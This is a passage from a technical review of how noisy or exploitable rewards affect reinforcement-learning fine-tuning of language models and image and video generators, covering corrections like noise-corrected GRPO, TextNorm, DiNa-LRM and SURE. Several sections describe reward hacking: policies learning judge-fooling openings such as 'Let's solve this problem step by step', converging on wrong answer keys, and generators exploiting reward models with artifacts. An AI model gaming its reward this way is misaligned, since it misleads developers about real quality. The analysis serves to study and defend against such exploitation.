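The theory in *Noise-corrected GRPO* covers tasks where every answer is truly right or wrong and the reward is 1 or 0. The false-positive rate a is the probability that a wrong answer gets a 1, and the false-negative rate b is the probability that a right answer gets a 0. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is the signal factor:

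(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, right answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, so the factor is 0.7, compared with 1 without noise. Randomly flipping preference labels with probability ε shrinks the training signal in the same way, by a factor of 1 − 2ε.

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, its average recorded reward is a + (1 − a − b)p. Subtracting this from the average reward of each kind of answer gives the average Dr.GRPO advantages:

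- right answer: (1 − a − b)(1 − p)
- wrong answer: −(1 − a − b)p

These are the noise-free advantages times the signal factor. As long as a + b is below 1, the noise on average shrinks the update without changing its direction. When a + b is above 1, the factor is negative and training favors wrong answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues study this boundary between noise that slows learning and noise that reverses it in *Rate or Fate?* (2026). They call the signal factor J and describe it as the verifier's distance from random guessing.

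On hard problems, noise shrinks GRPO's average update more than Dr.GRPO's because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the recorded rewards, which includes the noise. With the same a and b, GRPO's average update keeps 70% of its noise-free size when p is 0.5 but only 36% when p is 0.05. GRPO normally gives extra weight to problems with few right answers, and noise removes much of that extra weight.

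Individual updates are also much less reliable than the average update. At p = 0.05, only 19% of the answers recorded as successes, and therefore reinforced, are correct. The errors cancel over many samples, but a policy that learns from a few answers at a time can take many steps in the wrong direction first.

### Where training settles

El Mansouri and colleagues treat GRPO as a series of rounds. In each round, training finds the policy that maximizes the average advantage minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. As in the closed form given earlier, this policy's probability for each answer is the reference probability times exp(advantage/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

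Without noise, a right answer's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by 1/√(p(1 − p)). With noise, the average gap is

(1 − a − b) / √(F(1 − F)), where F = a + (1 − a − b)p

The odds of a right answer after the round are the reference odds times exp(gap/β). Suppose a = 0.2, b = 0.1 and β = 1, the reference policy succeeds 30% of the time and the current policy 50%:

| Step | Without noise | With noise |
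|---|---|---|
| Average recorded reward | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Standard deviation | 0.500 | 0.497 |
| Advantage gap | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Factor exp(gap/β) | 7.39 | 4.08 |
| Reference odds (0.3/0.7) times the factor | 3.17 | 1.75 |
| New success rate | 0.76 | 0.64 |

When the calculation is repeated, the noisy policy's success rate reaches 0.65 and stays there. The noise-free policy's success rate reaches 0.82, then 0.85, and eventually gets close to 1. El Mansouri and colleagues prove more generally that if a + b is below 1, the success rate stays above the reference policy's in every round but settles at a lower level than it would without noise.

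How much lower the noisy policy settles depends heavily on β. With β = 0.5 in the example, it settles at 0.97. El Mansouri and colleagues used 0.01 in their experiments, for which the formula gives a success rate of almost exactly 1 even with a = 0.4 and b = 0.5. But that much noise lowered one model's test accuracy from 74% to 48%, so the lower settling point can't explain most of the drop. The formula assumes exact averages and a complete optimization in every round, while real training takes small steps based on a few sampled answers (five per problem here). Slow and erratic learning over the ten passes through the data is a likelier cause.

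### Why a constant correction does so little

If a and b are known, a developer can replace the recorded reward r with

corrected reward = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the corrected reward is 1.14 for a recorded success and −0.29 for a recorded failure. On average, right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, as they would without noise.

Under Dr.GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes the constant shift and leaves only the division by 0.7, which multiplies every advantage by 1.43, including those of wrongly scored answers. The correction restores the average update to its noise-free size, but it doubles the variance of the recorded rewards and doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. A developer could get the same update by cutting β by 30% and raising the learning rate by 43%.

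Under GRPO the correction has no effect at all, because standardization cancels the division by 0.7 as well. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have. They compute the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part due to noise:

Z = variance of corrected rewards − [m · b(1 − b) + (1 − m) · a(1 − a)] / (1 − a − b)²

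Here m is the average corrected reward in the group. In a large group with a true success rate of 0.5, Z is 0.505 − 0.255 = 0.25, which equals the variance of the true rewards. The advantages are the centered corrected rewards divided by √Z.

Small groups are a problem for this estimate. Suppose one of five answers gets a reward of 1. With a = 0.2, false positives alone would produce one success in five wrong answers, so this success is weak evidence. But Z is only 0.08, and dividing by its square root raises the answer's advantage from 1.79 to 4.0. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, S-GRPO, which uses a single weight per group, would give this group no weight. Dividing by √Z can thus make training less stable where the rewards are least informative.

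Z can be negative, in which case El Mansouri and colleagues replace it with a small positive constant. For one reward model they tested, with a = 0.020 and b = 0.392, Z is negative when four out of five answers get a 1. If the constant is tiny, the advantages in that group become very large.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, avoid the cancellation by passing their corrected values to the loss without standardizing them. Their backward correction uses the corrected reward above. Its variance grows without limit as a + b approaches 1, so they also propose a forward correction, which needs only b. It gives each recorded success a coefficient of b and each recorded failure b − 1. For a right answer, the average is

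(1 − b) · b + b · (b − 1) = 0

and for a wrong answer it is

a · b + (1 − a)(b − 1) = −(1 − a − b)

Training therefore pushes wrong answers down and, on average, doesn't push right ones in either direction. The two coefficients always differ by 1, so using them is equivalent to subtracting 1 − b, rather than the group mean, from the recorded reward. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average direction of a policy update. That direction was already correct under this noise model, so the forward correction has no directional bias to remove, though it can make training steadier.

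### Tests of the corrections

El Mansouri and colleagues first flipped correct rewards at known rates and trained two small models on GSM8K with Dr.GRPO. The table gives test accuracy without and with the correction:

| a, b | Signal factor | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.0 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1% → 71.8% | 60.1% → 70.6% |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4% → 71.2% | 59.8% → 71.0% |
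| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% → 70.6% | 53.0% → 68.5% |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2% → 68.3% | 50.2% → 54.7% |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% → 56.3% | 35.0% → 38.5% |

The correction helped in every row, and in three rows Llama did better with corrected noisy rewards than with perfect ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. Since the correction only enlarges the updates, a simpler explanation is that the original settings kept them too small for this model. If so, a higher learning rate or a smaller KL penalty would have helped the noise-free run too, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

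They then used existing reward models, counting a positive score as 1 and a negative score as 0. To estimate the flip rates, they set aside 20% of the problems and spoiled half of the correct solutions by changing numbers or adding bugs to code. They counted how often the reward models accepted a spoiled solution or rejected a correct one.

| Task and policy | Reward model | a | b | Without correction | With correction |
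|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Math, Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | 0.020 | 0.392 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Math, Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Math, Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B | 0.020 | 0.392 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Code, Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.233 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Code, Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.233 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

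The largest gains are 6.7 percentage points in math and 1.5 in code. Errors in the estimated rates matter little here because, under Dr.GRPO, they change only the size of the update. A more serious concern is that errors in a corrupted textbook solution may be easier to detect than the policy's own mistakes, so the false-positive rate during training could be higher than the estimate.

The GRPO experiments give a rough idea of how much chance affects these results. One version corrects the rewards but keeps the ordinary standardization. As shown above, its advantages are the same as those of uncorrected GRPO, so the two should score about the same. They differed by 0.8 points with AceMath and by 3.7 with the other reward model, where the corrected version scored 72.8% and uncorrected GRPO 76.5%. El Mansouri and colleagues take the lower score as evidence that correcting the rewards alone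 does harm, but since the advantages are the same, the gap must come from chance or a detail of the implementation. Most of the gains with real reward models are no larger than this gap. The full correction by √Z raised accuracy by 2.7 and 2.8 points, and each setting had only one run.

Cai and colleagues ran five seeds and found smaller but steadier gains with real errors. Their main checker used fixed rules, which often reject right answers in an unexpected format. During training, they sent a random sample of the rejected answers to a small language model and used the share it overturned to estimate b. Across four models, the forward correction with this estimate raised average accuracy on six math benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rules alone. Giving the overturned answers a reward of 1 instead led to lower averages than the rules alone for three of the four models. This is surprising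 if overturning mostly fixes mistakes, and it suggests that the forward correction's gain doesn't come only from better knowledge of which answers are right.

In another test, Cai and colleagues made the noise depend on the answer's format. The checker rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Ordinary training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. The corrected version used the same verdicts and had no information about formats, so it can't have removed the bias toward some of them. Skipping GRPO's standardization may explain the gain. A run with uncorrected rewards and no standardization would test this.

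### Reward variance and learning speed

Weakening doubtful rewards can also slow learning when the rewards are right. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Reward variance is the variance of the reward across the policy's own outputs for a prompt. If a developer cuts all reward differences to a tenth, the variance falls to a hundredth and this minimum time grows 4.6-fold.

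High accuracy doesn't prevent this, because a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to produce.

Razin and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a gold reward model. They trained five proxies, which correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs. They also made a compressed version of the gold reward that kept its rankings but reduced the differences between scores. On a common scale, the variances were 0.31 to 0.63 for the proxies, 0.26 for the gold reward and 0.11 for the compressed one. They trained the policy with RLOO, which, like Dr.GRPO, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

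The gold score rose much more slowly under the compressed reward than under less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs, one proxy even raised it faster than training on the gold reward did. Proxies could lose this lead in longer runs, because the gold score leveled off sooner under them and sometimes fell. High reward variance therefore made the gold score rise faster, but accuracy mattered more for final quality.

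After one epoch, the increase in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The negative correlation is partly due to the choice of rewards, since both perfectly accurate ones had low variance. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the increase, at 0.94.

Several of the methods described earlier lower reward variance. PAR's sigmoid nearly erases the differences between high-scoring outputs, even if those differences are accurate. Pessimistic rewards have a similar effect when the best outputs are also the most uncertain. If three outputs have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 and uncertainties of 2, 1 and 0, subtracting the uncertainty leaves 2, 1 and 0. The ranking is the same, but the variance falls to a quarter and Dr.GRPO's updates are half as large. GRPO would undo this change because all the differences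 shrink by the same factor, but it can't undo the uneven compression of a sigmoid. Down-weighting advantages doesn't change the reward variance, but it shrinks the updates directly, which slows learning.

But a large spread in recorded rewards doesn't guarantee fast learning, because random flips add variance without helping the policy tell right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier example with p = 0.05, the recorded rewards have a variance of 0.18, but only 13% of it comes from the difference between right and wrong answers.

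### Training that survives heavy noise

Some experiments have found little harm even from very noisy rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped 40% of the reward outputs while training Qwen-2.5-7B on math. Its accuracy rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% for clean rewards. The signal factor was only 0.2, but the flips were unrelated to the content of the answers, so their effects could cancel over many samples.

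This result also depends on what the model already knew. Lv and colleagues rewarded the same model for phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking its answers, and its accuracy peaked above 70%. Most of the improvement therefore required no information about which answers were right. A model that has to learn something new from its rewards may tolerate much less noise.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that training on answer keys that were all supposed to be wrong gave accuracy within 5% of training on clean keys on MATH-500, a math benchmark. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that at least 16% of those supposedly wrong keys were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent expression.

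Zhu and Kang removed the problems with correct answer keys and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769, whose keys were all wrong. Its accuracy was 8.5% to 10% lower than with clean keys, and no better than when it was rewarded merely for putting the answer in a box. When they mixed right and wrong keys, the drop in accuracy grew from 1.5% with a tenth of the keys wrong to 9.8% with all of them wrong. With half of the keys wrong, they also tried five modified training algorithms, including Dr.GRPO and the forward correction with the true noise rates. All five scored 3.1% to 7.3% below training on clean keys.

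The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Flipping 40% of rewards lowered the score of Lv and colleagues' model by three points, and training with half the answer keys wrong lowered the score of Zhu and Kang's model by a little over 3% on MATH-500. Both models could improve a lot without correct rewards, which limits how much any noise could hurt them on these benchmarks.

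The harm was larger in a test with real human errors. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected the 62% that contained mistakes. They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on both the original and corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original examples, and the forward correction didn't consistently help.

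### Errors a policy can seek out

Unlike a random flip of the reward, a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time. Sampling more answers to the problem doesn't cancel the error, and training makes the rewarded answer more common. A constant correction can't fix this, because it treats problems with right and wrong keys alike.

The harm also depends on whether the policy can find the rewarded answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* argues that a label affects training only if the policy can produce an output that matches it. The wrong keys in Zhu and Kang's main experiment came from the base model's own mistakes, so the policy found them easily. Its average reward was 149% higher than with clean keys, but its outputs became less varied, and given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the base model.

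Answer keys that the policy rarely matches can still lower its accuracy. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as keys, accuracy was between 6.7% and 27.8% below the base model's. GRPO's standardization may be partly responsible, because if only one of the 16 answers they sampled per problem matches the random key, that answer gets an advantage of 3.9.

A policy can exploit a judge more generally when the judge wrongly accepts answers containing certain phrases, because the policy can add those phrases to any answer. Cai and colleagues cite false-positive rates of 35% to 66.8% for language-model judges when an answer opens with a line such as "Let's solve this problem step by step".

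An average flip rate can miss this, as a made-up example shows. 30% of a policy's answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of those. It accepts 20% of ordinary wrong answers but 95% of wrong answers with a certain opening, which at first appears in only 1% of wrong answers. The average false-positive rate is then 0.21 and the signal factor is 0.69, much as in the earlier example.

But a wrong answer with the opening gets a reward 0.05 higher than a right answer. At β = 0.01, the policy that maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty gives wrong answers with the opening 78% of the time and right answers 22% of the time, down from 30% under the reference policy. The guarantee of improvement over the reference policy fails here because it assumes that all wrong answers to a problem have the same false-positive rate.

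Correcting the rewards with the initial rates makes this worse. Dividing by 0.69 increases the advantage of the opening from 0.05 to 0.07, and the optimal policy then answers correctly only 3% of the time.

By then, almost every wrong answer has the opening, so a new estimate of a would be 0.95 and the signal factor would be −0.05. A developer can therefore detect the problem by measuring false positives again on the current policy's outputs. The online estimate that Cai and colleagues use would not detect it, because it rechecks only rejected answers and the judge accepts nearly all the wrong answers.

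## Evidence from image and video generators

When an image generator exploits its reward, the damage is often easy to see. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, to write requested words legibly, using a text-recognition program as the reward. With GRPO and no KL penalty, the average text score rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but the pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds and visual artifacts. The reward measured only the text, so training did not penalize damage to the rest of the picture.

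Researchers have tried confidence-based rewards, reliability weights and selective KL penalties on image and video generators. They have often evaluated the results with other reward models instead of people, which makes the gains harder to interpret.

### TextNorm: one image, several prompts

*Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) introduced TextNorm, an early form of confidence-based reward for images. TextNorm scores one picture against several prompts, unlike an ensemble, which uses several reward models to score one picture against one prompt.

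Suppose the prompt x₀ is "a photo of two dogs". TextNorm also scores the image y against contrastive prompts, which have similar wording but a different meaning, such as "a photo of three dogs". Simple rules can produce these for easy prompts. For harder ones, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write them, guided by examples of mistakes that image generators often make. The new reward is the softmax of the original one:

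exp(r(x₀, y)/τ) / [exp(r(x₀, y)/τ) + Σ exp(r(xⱼ, y)/τ)]

The sum runs over the contrastive prompts xⱼ, and the temperature τ determines how much a small lead counts. With τ = 0.1, two images for the same prompt might compare as follows:

| Image | Reward for its own prompt | Rewards for two contrastive prompts | Softmax | TextNorm reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 1 / (1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻³) | 0.71 |
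| Second | 1.0 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁶) | 0.99 |

The raw reward ranks the first image higher, but TextNorm reverses the order. The first image scores almost as high for "three dogs" as for "two dogs", so its high raw score is weak evidence that it shows the right number of dogs.

With a single contrastive prompt, TextNorm's formula becomes a sigmoid of the difference between two rewards, as in PAR. But PAR compares two outputs for one prompt, while TextNorm compares two prompts for one output, so the two methods cancel different errors. If a reward model adds 0.3 points to every glossy image regardless of the prompt, the bonus appears in every term of the softmax and cancels. TextNorm can therefore remove a systematic error that an ensemble would miss if all its members shared it. But it removes real differences in quality in the same way. If a sharper version of an image scores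 0.3 points higher under every prompt, its TextNorm reward doesn't change.

The temperature also has to suit the reward model. Kim and colleagues report how two reward models trained on human preferences, ImageReward and PickScore, score an image against its prompt, "a deer and an orange", and four contrastive prompts. The five scores span 1.8 points for ImageReward but only 0.03 for PickScore. At τ = 0.1, the image's TextNorm reward would be 0.95 with ImageReward and 0.22 with PickScore, barely above the 0.20 it would get if all five scores were equal.

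*Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026) rewards a generator for recovering noise added to its own images. Like the self-confidence rewards for language models described earlier, this reward measures the policy's confidence, not the reliability of a reward model's score.

### The TIA2 benchmark

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark called TIA2 to test how well rewards agree with people. They assembled 550 prompts, generated 50 images for each with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and had three annotators judge whether each of the 27,500 images matched its prompt. An image counts as good if at least two annotators approved it, which happened for 42% of the images.

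The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good image gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Averaged over the prompts, the results were:

| Reward | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.764 |
| PickScore with random alternative prompts | 0.641 |
| PickScore with contrastive prompts | 0.780 |
| PickScore and ImageReward, both with contrastive prompts | 0.822 |

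Normalizing over random prompts did worse than not normalizing at all, so the choice of prompts matters. The contrastive prompts added 0.016, while the second reward model added 0.042, or about 70% of the total gain. On another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, the contrastive prompts contributed about 40% of the gain. Kim and colleagues don't report results for the two reward models combined without TextNorm, so it's unclear how much a plain average would have achieved.

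TextNorm helped most with counting, where AUROC rose from 0.731 with PickScore to 0.807. But normalization can ruin a correct ranking. For images of one automobile, AUROC was 0.94 with ImageReward and 1.00 with PickScore, but 0.08 with TextNorm. If almost all the images for this easy prompt were good, the 0.08 could depend on a single bad image.

### What people preferred

Kim and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning. For supervised fine-tuning, they generated 100 images per prompt, kept the ten with the highest reward and weighted each by its reward during training. For each method, three annotators compared 60 sets of four images from the TextNorm generator with sets from the original generator and from generators trained on ImageReward or PickScore.

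After supervised fine-tuning, TextNorm won about twice as often as it lost on how well images matched their prompts, and its image quality was similar or slightly better. After reinforcement learning, its lead on prompt matching was even larger, but its image quality was worse.

Kim and colleagues suspect that the loss of quality comes from the benchmark they used to tune TextNorm. They had told its annotators to judge the match with the prompt first and to consider image quality only if it was poor enough to affect the match. Another possible cause is TextNorm's formula. Image quality that raises the reward equally under every prompt cancels in the softmax, so the generator can lose that quality without losing reward. This would affect reinforcement learning more than training on images that the original generator had already produced.

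These human judgments are valuable evidence, but the test is small. The fine-tuning used ten prompts from each of the benchmark's three categories. At eight images per prompt, the 60 sets correspond to exactly those 30 prompts, so the test doesn't seem to include new prompts. Kim and colleagues had also used the benchmark containing these prompts to tune the temperature and the penalty for disagreement between reward models, although they describe the tuning as light.

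Kim and colleagues also used each reward to decide when to stop its own training run. They selected the earliest checkpoint at which the most images scored higher than the original generator's under that reward. A reward could therefore lead to better results through better updates or a better stopping point.

Kim and colleagues ran a simpler test that required neither training nor choosing a checkpoint. They generated 16, 64 or 256 images per prompt, and annotators compared the four that each reward ranked highest. On matching the prompt, TextNorm's selections won two to three times as often as they lost against those of ImageReward and PickScore, with little or no loss of image quality. This is good evidence that TextNorm ranks ordinary images better, but the test didn't include images from a generator that had learned to exploit TextNorm.

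### Reward models as judges

Later work on image generators often saves the cost of human evaluation by judging images with reward models that were not used in training.

These judges are only moderately accurate. In a comparison on four public sets of human preferences, ImageReward agreed with people on 65% of pairs, PickScore on 69%, HPSv2 on 70% and HPSv3, a newer and larger reward model, on 75%. A bias they share with the reward used in training is a greater danger. If the judges and the training reward all favor polished portraits, a generator that turns every scene into a polished portrait will seem to improve on every measure.

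A falling score from a separate judge is more informative than a rising one. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes training in which the optimized reward, such as HPSv2.1, rises while other reward metrics and visible quality deteriorate. A shared bias can't easily explain that split. But if all the scores rise together, the images may be better, or they may share a feature that all the reward models overrate.

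Reward models for image generators sometimes share errors. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that generators trained on a variety of reward models tended to produce images with artifacts, and that combining several rewards only partly solved the problem. The paper adds a small reward model, trained on a curated set of images, to penalize artifacts. This model provides information that the other rewards lack and that reweighting them would not supply.

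The sharpness-aware method instead changes the reward's gradient, which some training methods use to update the generator directly. It flattens the reward with respect to both the image and the reward model's weights, so the generator gains less from features that score well only under very specific conditions. Like SignCert-PO, it treats a reward as unreliable if a small change would undo it. It would probably not remove a flaw that persists under small changes, such as a broad preference for portraits.

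### DiNa-LRM: uncertainty from the noise level

Many image generators remove noise from a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and turn it into pixels only at the end. A reward model that scores latents can judge an unfinished picture and avoids the computation needed to decode it. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a model, DiNa-LRM, from the network inside Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Training a generator with DiNa-LRM needed 51% less peak memory than training with HPSv3.

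A very noisy latent reveals little about the finished picture, so the reward model should be less confident about it. DiNa-LRM uses the Gaussian preference model described earlier, but it doesn't learn the variance. It gives every latent at noise level σ a variance of

2σ² + 0.01

where σ runs from 0 for a finished picture to 1 for pure noise. If one latent leads another by 0.5 points, its predicted chance of winning is 98% at σ = 0.1 and 62% at σ = 0.8. A wrong label therefore has less effect on the reward model at high noise levels.

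On the four sets of human preferences, DiNa-LRM predicted the preferred image 71.5% of the time. Fixing the variance lowered accuracy to 70.7%, and also training only on clean images lowered it to 64.9%. Most of the improvement over the clean-image version came from training at many noise levels. Adjusting the variance raised accuracy by 3.4 points on HPDv2, but by less than half a point or not at all on the other three datasets.

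This variance can't identify unreliable images during generator training. Liu and colleagues scored every image at the same noise level, 0.4, so the formula would have given them all the same variance. They used the reward without adjusting it for uncertainty.

In a 150-step run, PickScore, which the training didn't use, rose along with DiNa-LRM's reward. In longer runs with a version of GRPO, PickScore stopped rising or fell. The generator began to add people that the prompt hadn't mentioned and drifted toward an anime style unless the prompt asked for realism. A KL penalty and tighter limits on each update delayed these problems. The errors are systematic and have little to do with how noisy a latent is.

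### SURE: a variance for each sample

Two latents at the same noise level can differ in how clearly they show their subject. *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps DiNa-LRM's variance formula and adds a learned part that depends on the latent, the prompt and the stage of denoising. The method, SURE, learns this extra variance from ordinary preference labels. It consists of a reward model, SURE-LRM, and a training procedure, SURE-REFL.

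SURE-REFL doesn't calculate advantages. It takes the gradient of the reward at selected denoising steps and moves the generator toward a higher reward at each one. A reliability weight scales this push for each sample. If V is a sample's total variance and ρ = 1/√V, the weight is

β₀ + λ · min(max(ρ/ρ̄ − 1, 0), B)

Here ρ̄ is the average of ρ over the samples at the same denoising step, β₀ is a base weight, λ sets the strength of the adjustment and B caps it. The procedure blocks gradients through the weight, so the generator can't gain by making the reward model more confident without raising the reward.

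Suppose four samples have variances of 0.25, 1, 1 and 4, which makes ρ̄ equal to 1.125. With β₀ = 1, λ = 1 and B = 0.5, the weights are:

| Variance | ρ | ρ/ρ̄ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.78 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 1 |

Samples with below-average reliability all keep the base weight, however uncertain they are. The sample with a variance of 4 counts as much as those with a variance of 1, and its share of the total weight falls only from 25% to 22%. With these settings, SURE-REFL mildly favors confident rewards, mainly by increasing the influence of reliable samples. If β₀ is zero, samples with below-average reliability get no weight, so the first sample determines the whole update.

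If all the samples at a step are equally doubtful, every ratio is 1 and every sample gets the base weight. SURE-REFL then trains on them as strongly as on a batch of equally reliable samples.

Li and colleagues say that comparing samples only at the same step prevents the shared noise level from dominating the weights, but this is only partly true because the shared variance still makes the ratios more similar. In their data, the average learned variance was 0.07 for the pairs people were most confident about and 0.24 for those they were least confident about. If these values were the same at every noise level, and the constant in the formula were 0.01 as in DiNa-LRM, ρ would be 66% higher for the high-confidence pairs than for the low-confidence pairs at σ = 0.1, but only 6% higher at σ = 0.8. SURE's weights may therefore have little effect early in denoising, when the latents are noisiest.

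### Does the learned variance find mistakes?

SURE-LRM predicted the preferred image more often than DiNa-LRM with each of the three generator networks that Li and colleagues used. Its accuracy with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was 73.54%, compared with 71.49% for DiNa-LRM. The accuracies were 72.17% and 69.87% with FLUX.1-dev, and 70.70% and 70.17% with Z-Image-Turbo. These figures measure agreement with human preferences, so they are more direct evidence than scores from another reward model.

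The learned variance may not be the main reason for the improvement. Liu and colleagues tested two changes to DiNa-LRM that did not involve a separate variance for each sample. Combining three noise levels when scoring an image raised the model to 72.48%, and using features from 20 layers of the network instead of 12 raised it to 72.76%.

SURE-LRM's training loss also adds three terms to the preference loss. One discourages large variances, another requires a minimum gap between the preferred and rejected images, and the third keeps scores near zero. The preference loss alone gave 52.0% accuracy, close to chance. Removing only the variance term lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 68.7%, which fits the earlier point that a reward model can raise its variance instead of correcting its scores. Li and colleagues' main ablation doesn't include a model with the same losses and a fixed variance, which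 would show what learning the variance adds.

They tested the variance directly on 2,000 pairs. It was 24% higher on average for pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly. When they kept only the half with the lowest variance, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 90.1%. But as Li and colleagues point out, the reward model had seen these pairs in training. Training itself raises the variance on wrongly ranked pairs, so some of this relationship would appear even if the variance were useless on new images.

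The variance also agreed fairly well with people's confidence in their judgments, with a rank correlation of 0.80, which suggests that the variance detects ambiguous comparisons. The correlation doesn't show that the variance would rise for an image that exploits a systematic error, because people and the reward model might both find the comparison easy and still disagree about which image is better.

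For video, SURE-LRM used the network from Wan2.1, a text-to-video generator with 14 billion parameters. It correctly predicted human preferences in 72.31% of cases on one dataset and 71.70% on another, compared with 72.03% and 71.64% for VisionReward, the best baseline. The first dataset has 820 comparisons, so SURE-LRM's lead there is about two comparisons. Its practical advantage is that it matches VisionReward's accuracy without decoding the video.

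### SURE's results after training

Li and colleagues next trained three image generators with SURE-REFL and scored their images with HPSv2.1, ImageReward and PickScore. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. ViPO is a competing method that distributes the reward across parts of an image.

| Training | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2890 | 1.068 | 22.40 |
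| Flow-GRPO | 0.3024 | 1.112 | 22.46 |
| DiNa-LRM | 0.3146 | 1.200 | 22.61 |
| ViPO | 0.3223 | 1.318 | 22.71 |
| SURE-REFL | 0.3375 | 1.370 | 22.73 |

SURE-REFL had the best score in eight of nine comparisons across the three generators. In the ninth, PickScore for FLUX.1-dev, it was just behind ViPO. The three scores for LPO, a competing method, are identical on Z-Image-Turbo and FLUX.1-dev, which is very unlikely for two different generators and may be a copying error. The comparisons with DiNa-LRM and ViPO don't depend on the LPO scores.

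All three judges are learned reward models, so the higher scores show that the improvement carries over to other reward models. However, the judges may be worse at recognizing good images than SURE-LRM, the reward model they are used to check. On the four sets of human preferences, SURE-LRM matched people's choices more often than ImageReward, PickScore or HPSv2, the predecessor of HPSv2.1.

The stability test is more informative because one of its scores falls. When Li and colleagues trained a generator on DiNa-LRM's reward, that reward kept rising after HPSv3 began to fall. With SURE-REFL, the two scores rose together for longer and ended higher. HPSv3 is also a learned reward, but it predicted human preferences most accurately of the rewards compared.

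Even so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reliability weight. SURE-REFL also has a more accurate reward model and gives feedback at several denoising steps. The main ablation removes terms from the reward model's loss but never sets λ to zero, which would give every sample the same weight and leave everything else unchanged. The better reward model could therefore account for most of the improvement.

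For video, Li and colleagues trained Wan2.1 with SURE-REFL and tested it on VBench, an automatic benchmark that measures properties such as smooth motion and the correct position of objects. The model's total score rose from 0.809 to 0.836, compared with 0.825 for the best competing methods. It improved most at showing the requested objects and placing them correctly, with scores rising from 0.73 to 0.86 for spatial relationships and from 0.70 to 0.80 for showing several objects together. DanceGRPO kept the main subject more consistent than SURE-REFL did, and ViPO produced more movement.

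VBench checks many separate properties, so it would be harder to exploit than a single preference score. But it is still an automatic judge, and neither the video result nor the image results include a run with the reliability weights turned off. Li and colleagues put their human study in a supplement, and all the results in the main paper rely on learned or automatic scores.

### GARDO: a KL penalty for suspicious images

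GARDO (He et al.) leaves the proxy reward unchanged and applies a KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images in each batch whose rewards appear most uncertain, whereas an ordinary KL penalty applies to every image.

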